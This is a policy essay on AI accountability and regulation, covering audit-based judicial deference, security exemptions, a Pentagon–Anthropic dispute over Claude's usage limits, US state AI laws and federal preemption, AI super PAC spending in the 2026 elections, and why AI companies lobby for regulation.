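Courts can impose the strongest remedy, but often act late. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined government databases to look for welfare fraud. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could use the information to avoid detection. The court said it could not verify how the system worked, and held that the law authorizing it violated the right to private life.

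### Making judicial deference depend on an audit

US judges often defer to an agency on technical questions because they cannot easily check the answers. Caputo proposes that an agency using AI should get this deference only if it has had the AI system audited.

An agency would keep a file on each important AI system, recording its purpose, data, test results, known failures, later changes and the official responsible. The file would also list anything the vendor refused to reveal. If an independent auditor confirmed that the agency had met set standards, a court would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. If there had been no audit, the court would treat the agency's decision more sceptically.

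An update could also trigger new duties. If retraining a model substantially changed how many people received disability benefits, for example, the agency would have to announce the change and explain its expected effects. Otherwise, the agency could in effect change a rule by updating software.

Under this standard, the court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* would not have deferred to the Medicaid formula, since Idaho had never measured how many people the formula gave too little. The proposal also gives agencies a reason to test their systems before a dispute begins. A vendor's secrecy would not block a case, because the judge could let the challenger's experts see the material in confidence. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

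Judges might accept a poor audit as readily as a good one. New York's Comptroller found problems in many of the audits a city department had approved, and a judge with less technical help might miss such problems too. A person who has just lost benefits would then have to overcome a presumption with evidence from the agency's own file. The court should therefore look at who chose the auditor and whether the audit measured errors in real cases.

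Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies with outside bodies such as inspectors general and the GAO, and would add central review of the most important systems. He suggests that the White House budget office could do this central review. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. A reviewer inside the White House would answer to the same president as the agency it reviews, so the GAO would be a better choice for politically sensitive systems.

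### Exemptions for security and policing

Many laws on public-sector AI exclude the uses that affect people's liberty most. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police and migration authorities must register certain high-risk systems, but in a non-public part of the EU's database. In the United States, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their uses of AI in the federal inventory.

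Some of this secrecy is necessary. A fraudster who knows which signals a system checks can avoid them, and an enemy could exploit a published weakness in a military system. But like most grounds for secrecy, these are stronger reasons not to publish the details than not to show them to a reviewer with a security clearance. The exemptions also cover much more than military uses. In New York, state agencies use AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, and the state's auditors found too little central guidance and oversight of such systems, according to Government Technology.

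Secrecy can also prevent a court from hearing a case. Plaintiffs who challenged a US surveillance law could not prove that the government would intercept their communications, because only the government knew whom it was watching. The US Supreme Court rejected their challenge in 2013 for lack of that proof.

A narrower exemption would let an agency keep a system off the public register but not hide it from an inspector with security clearance. Someone outside the agency would approve each exemption for a fixed period, and the government would publish the number of exempt systems. Legislators could then see whether an exemption meant for a few sensitive tools had grown to cover hundreds.

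### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about limits the company had placed on the government's use of its AI model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

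In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

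On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier that might, for example, sabotage its systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

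The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The only written justification was a four-page memo. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which made little sense if he feared sabotage.

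On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would accept it. The appeals ruling therefore still stands, regardless of Lin's decision on the other designation.

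The government has a serious argument about who should control military tools. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company over a military decision. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank that supports the administration's position, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

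This argument is a better justification for choosing another supplier than for punishing Anthropic. The company's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. A supplier that fears such punishment may decide not to ask how the military uses its product.

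Anthropic's restrictions gave the public little protection, including against surveillance, even while they were in force. They existed only in contracts, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government's version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The company could also change its terms without consulting the public, and it had already loosened them for national security customers.

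Under an "all lawful uses" contract, suppliers have to trust the government's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, often in secret. Congress could write the most important limits into law, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary could remove them alone. It could also require the Pentagon to keep usage logs, including risk scores like those Claude already produced. The Pentagon would have to show these logs to an inspector who has security clearance and is outside the department's chain of command. The inspector could report violations to Congress without revealing the operations, and suppliers would not have to monitor their own customer.

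## Defending the rules against lobbying, preemption and lawsuits

Opponents can weaken an accountability law at every stage. They can narrow the draft, persuade a governor to veto or amend it, postpone its start or leave its regulator short of money. After that, they can challenge it in court or get a higher level of government to replace it with a weaker law.

### From first draft to starting date

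California legislators weakened SB 1047 somewhat before Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to be able to shut them down and to undergo yearly outside audits. Early versions also created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before anyone was hurt. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the agency and restrict such lawsuits, and they largely did both. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it judged models by size and cost, not by whether people used them in risky settings.

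SB 53 replaced most of these duties with disclosure. A draft from the summer of 2025 still required outside audits from 2030, but the final version dropped them. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The law makes a much narrower concession by letting state officials accept an equivalent federal incident report instead of a Californian one.

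In New York, the governor asked for the main changes to the RAISE Act. Legislators passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to amend it, a common arrangement in the state. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

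Illinois kept outside audits but delayed them until 2028, a year after the law takes effect. It also barred private lawsuits under the law. It is unclear who asked for either provision. The delay is easy to defend because few organisations could audit a frontier developer today. The bar on private suits protects companies from speculative claims, but it also means nobody can enforce the law if the attorney general chooses not to.

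The EU postponed rules it had already enacted. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, noting that the technical standards companies needed were late. The amendments moved most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From December 2026, the same package also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which suggests that legislators could still act quickly against a harm few companies wanted to defend.

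A legislature can also leave a law intact but not fund its enforcement. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said one federal proposal would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue violations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### Challenges in court

A lawsuit can weaken a law even if no judge rules on it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring did not discriminate. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, arguing that the law violated its freedom of speech, and the Justice Department also challenged it, claiming that it violated equal protection. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's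 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits were only one cause, because Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original.

Companies have three main constitutional arguments against state AI laws:

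- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most tolerant of duties to disclose plain facts about a product. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects.
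- **Taking of property.** Trade secrets are property, so a company can argue that forced publication takes them without compensation. xAI used this argument and the one about speech against California's law on training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued.
- **Interference with interstate commerce.** States may not discriminate against businesses from other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold there, although most of the farms were elsewhere.

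These arguments favour laws that require companies to disclose facts, such as test results and dates, and to submit trade secrets to an official in confidence. SB 53 is more vulnerable to legal challenge where it makes a company describe its approach to catastrophic risk, because that involves opinion. California can reply that each company writes its own framework, about its own product. Legislators should also state in the law that if a court strikes down one clause, the others survive.

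### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can list the state laws it wants to displace. Courts can also infer preemption if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the federal one, or if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state law. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

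In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without any federal rules to replace them. In July the Senate removed this moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried something similar without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and asked officials to recommend a preemption law (Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order cannot repeal state laws, because a president can direct federal officials but only Congress can legislate. The task force still has to persuade a judge, and by late November no court had ruled on the administration's arguments.

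In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer law would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, but it could still make a state hesitate, as could a direct request. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed a Utah lawmaker to drop an AI transparency bill, and that he still won his next race.

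Only Congress can settle the matter, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed progressively narrower versions of preemption:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What states would keep | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Mainly laws that treat AI like other technology | Rejected by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws aimed at the development of AI models, for three years | General laws, common-law claims, rules on use and deployment | Draft, succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
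| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, state procurement | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Any more protective law | Proposal for the next Congress |

The Great American AI Act defined development as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this definition could have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner reported that the Illinois law would have survived. DLA Piper's reading fits the wording better, since developers write their frameworks and assess most risks before they release a model. The preemption and the federal duties would both have expired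 after three years, so Congress could later have renewed the preemption without the duties.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, also opposed preemption, calling it a "non-starter".

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers only "new substantive obligations", so the three existing state laws would probably stay in force. But California might not be able to strengthen SB 53. The embedded evaluators in its proposed ASSURE Act look like a new auditing duty, which the clause would block. The state's power to issue emergency orders is harder to classify, because an order to suspend a model is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

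Timing could also create a gap. The federal duty to hire a licensed verifier would start at least a year after licensing began. If the preemption applied from the day the bill passed, states could not pass new audit laws in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by starting each part of the preemption only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

Trahan's revision would make the federal standard a minimum for state laws instead of a maximum. Someone would then have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which could be hard if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but accepted less detail in them. A sensible rule would keep the state law in force unless a challenger proved that it gave less protection or that no company could obey both laws.

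Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard but that state laws will still vary.

### One national standard or many state laws

A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so any state that restricts training makes policy for the whole country. California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would let a state office limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research, according to Newsweek. The limit would affect people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. Another state could set a different limit or forbid what California requires, and King argues that contradictory rules could force companies to build separate products or leave some states. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that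 can judge dangers no state office could assess. During an emergency, a developer should not have to file a different form in each state while it is trying to contain the danger.

One argument for state laws is that Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, while three states have. DLA Piper notes that the federal draft's disclosure, audit and whistleblower sections borrowed heavily from those states' laws. States can try different rules and correct the ones that fail. They can also enforce rules when a federal official is too friendly with the industry or too busy. After the Hugging Face attack, no federal regulator had the power to order an inspection, but state attorneys general demanded evidence and later sued. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

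The three existing laws are so similar that a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. The argument that the rules contradict each other is therefore weak for disclosure, but it would be much stronger for limits on training. Congress could reasonably reserve the power to set those limits, provided that it uses it. For disclosure, audits and incident reports, a federal floor with one shared reporting form would remove most of the duplication without making every state depend on a single regulator.

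### What AI money did in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, disagree about regulation. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption without them. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Anthropic has stipulated that its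 donation may not pay for election campaigns, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

The table combines figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, for some of the most closely watched races:

| Race | AI-funded spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
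| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
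| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Both networks could claim high win rates before November, but a group can win often by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White calculates that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18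 competitive ones.

The results therefore do not show that AI money can reliably elect a candidate, or that it is harmless. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and a legislator elsewhere who saw $8 million spent to defeat him might decide not to write a similar bill, which would not show up in any election result. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores had more AI money behind him than against him.

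The November losses are also hard to interpret because they may have had other causes. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Democrats did well almost everywhere and that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so the money may even have hurt her. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Much of the rest of the general election money went to safe seats, where it could earn the gratitude of candidates certain to be in office when Congress votes on preemption.

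The $79 million also excludes races for state office, although many AI rules begin in the states. Jenkins reports that more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to those races by August. Legislators' behaviour would be better evidence of influence than spending totals. A researcher could compare members who received help or faced a credible threat with similar members who experienced neither, and check whether they later sponsored different bills or asked for different amendments.

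### Why companies ask to be regulated

In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Microsoft has called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

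These companies may sincerely fear what they are building. A developer that wants to be careful has good reason to want a law, because it loses customers if it slows down alone. If fear is the main motive, we would expect the company to support duties that cost it money, keep supporting them when legislators make them stricter, and adopt them voluntarily before they become law. Anthropic gave METR's team almost the same access as its own staff, which is evidence for this motive. It also removed most of the key evidence from METR's published assessment, which is evidence against it, though commercial worries could explain the removal.

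A company may instead expect regulation anyway and want to influence its content, so it would praise a bill in public and ask for exceptions in private. OpenAI's request for shortcuts under SB 53 and Anthropic's request to narrow SB 1047 both fit this explanation, although each company could sincerely have thought the original was badly designed. Fortune (2026) reports that in one Illinois primary, groups from the two rival AI networks spent on opposite sides, yet both opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation.

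The remaining suspicion is that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. A $10 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, but 0.03% for one that earns $30 billion. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because its audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Three such audits would equal at most 3% of that spending. Lobbying for lower thresholds, or for duties that only the company's own product already met, would be stronger evidence of this motive.

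California's ASSURE Act would let the state choose the evaluators, so companies' responses to it will be a useful test of their support for audits. A company that supports audits but opposes the bill only for this reason probably wants control over the result, unless it can name a specific security problem and accept a remedy for it. Legislators could learn more by requiring companies to publish the amendments they request, because federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not the changes it wanted.

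### Defences and their costs

A regulator that collects fees from developers depends less on yearly budget votes. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for its regulator from 2027 to 2029, along with fees from large developers and their auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. But a regulator may become reluctant to offend the companies that pay it. American drug companies have funded much of the review of new medicines since 1992, and the Food and Drug Administration negotiates its performance targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. Setting fees by a formula in the statute, such as a fixed share of each developer's computing costs, would leave less to negotiate, though Congress could still change the formula. The Consumer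 Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the central bank to avoid yearly votes, and in 2025 Congress nearly halved the amount it could draw.

Dividing power among regulators, attorneys general, courts and legislative committees means a company has to win over several bodies instead of one. But companies can reasonably complain about duplicate demands and conflicting instructions, and each body may assume that another is handling the problem. A law can name a lead body to collect routine reports and let the others read them, while each keeps its own power to investigate. If the lead body does nothing by a set date, the others should not have to wait for it.

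Limits on job moves reduce officials' temptation to please a future employer. Senior US officials generally may not lobby their former agency for a year after they leave, but they can join a company at once and advise its lobbyists. A two-year ban on working for any developer they supervised would close that gap. As with auditors, the ban would also discourage good candidates, so the government would have to pay more. The Great American AI Act would have allowed higher pay for technical experts. The draft would also have required temporary fellows from outside government to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental functions.

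An automatic deadline makes delay visible because somebody has to vote to change it, but it doesn't prevent delay, as EU legislators showed when they voted to change theirs. A stronger design adds a simpler duty that applies if the deadline is missed. If technical standards for a hiring tool are late, for example, its developer would have to publish its own tests and explain why it considers them adequate. Companies can fairly object that they would pay to comply twice, first with the temporary rule and then with the final one. That is a reason to keep the temporary rule short, and it gives companies a reason to help finish the standards. A preemption clause should expire unless Congress renews it, but the safety duties should continue until Congress repeals them.

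Competition law targets the wealth and customer dependence that give large companies their influence. Authorities can block mergers, forbid exclusive deals between AI developers and cloud providers, and make it easier for customers to move their data to another supplier. If customers could switch easily, they could ask their suppliers harder questions, and no single company could threaten a government with the loss of an essential service.

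Competition has a serious drawback for safety, because more rivals may mean more pressure to release models early and more companies for a small regulator to inspect. Rivals that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, so legislators would need a narrow exemption for safety agreements that a public authority has approved. If Burnat and Davidson's model is right, competition also cannot replace inspection, because easier switching alone reduced the harm in their example but did not eliminate it.

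Competition cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines during the case. A similar case brought against an AI company in 2027 might not end until 2032, four years after Illinois's first audits.
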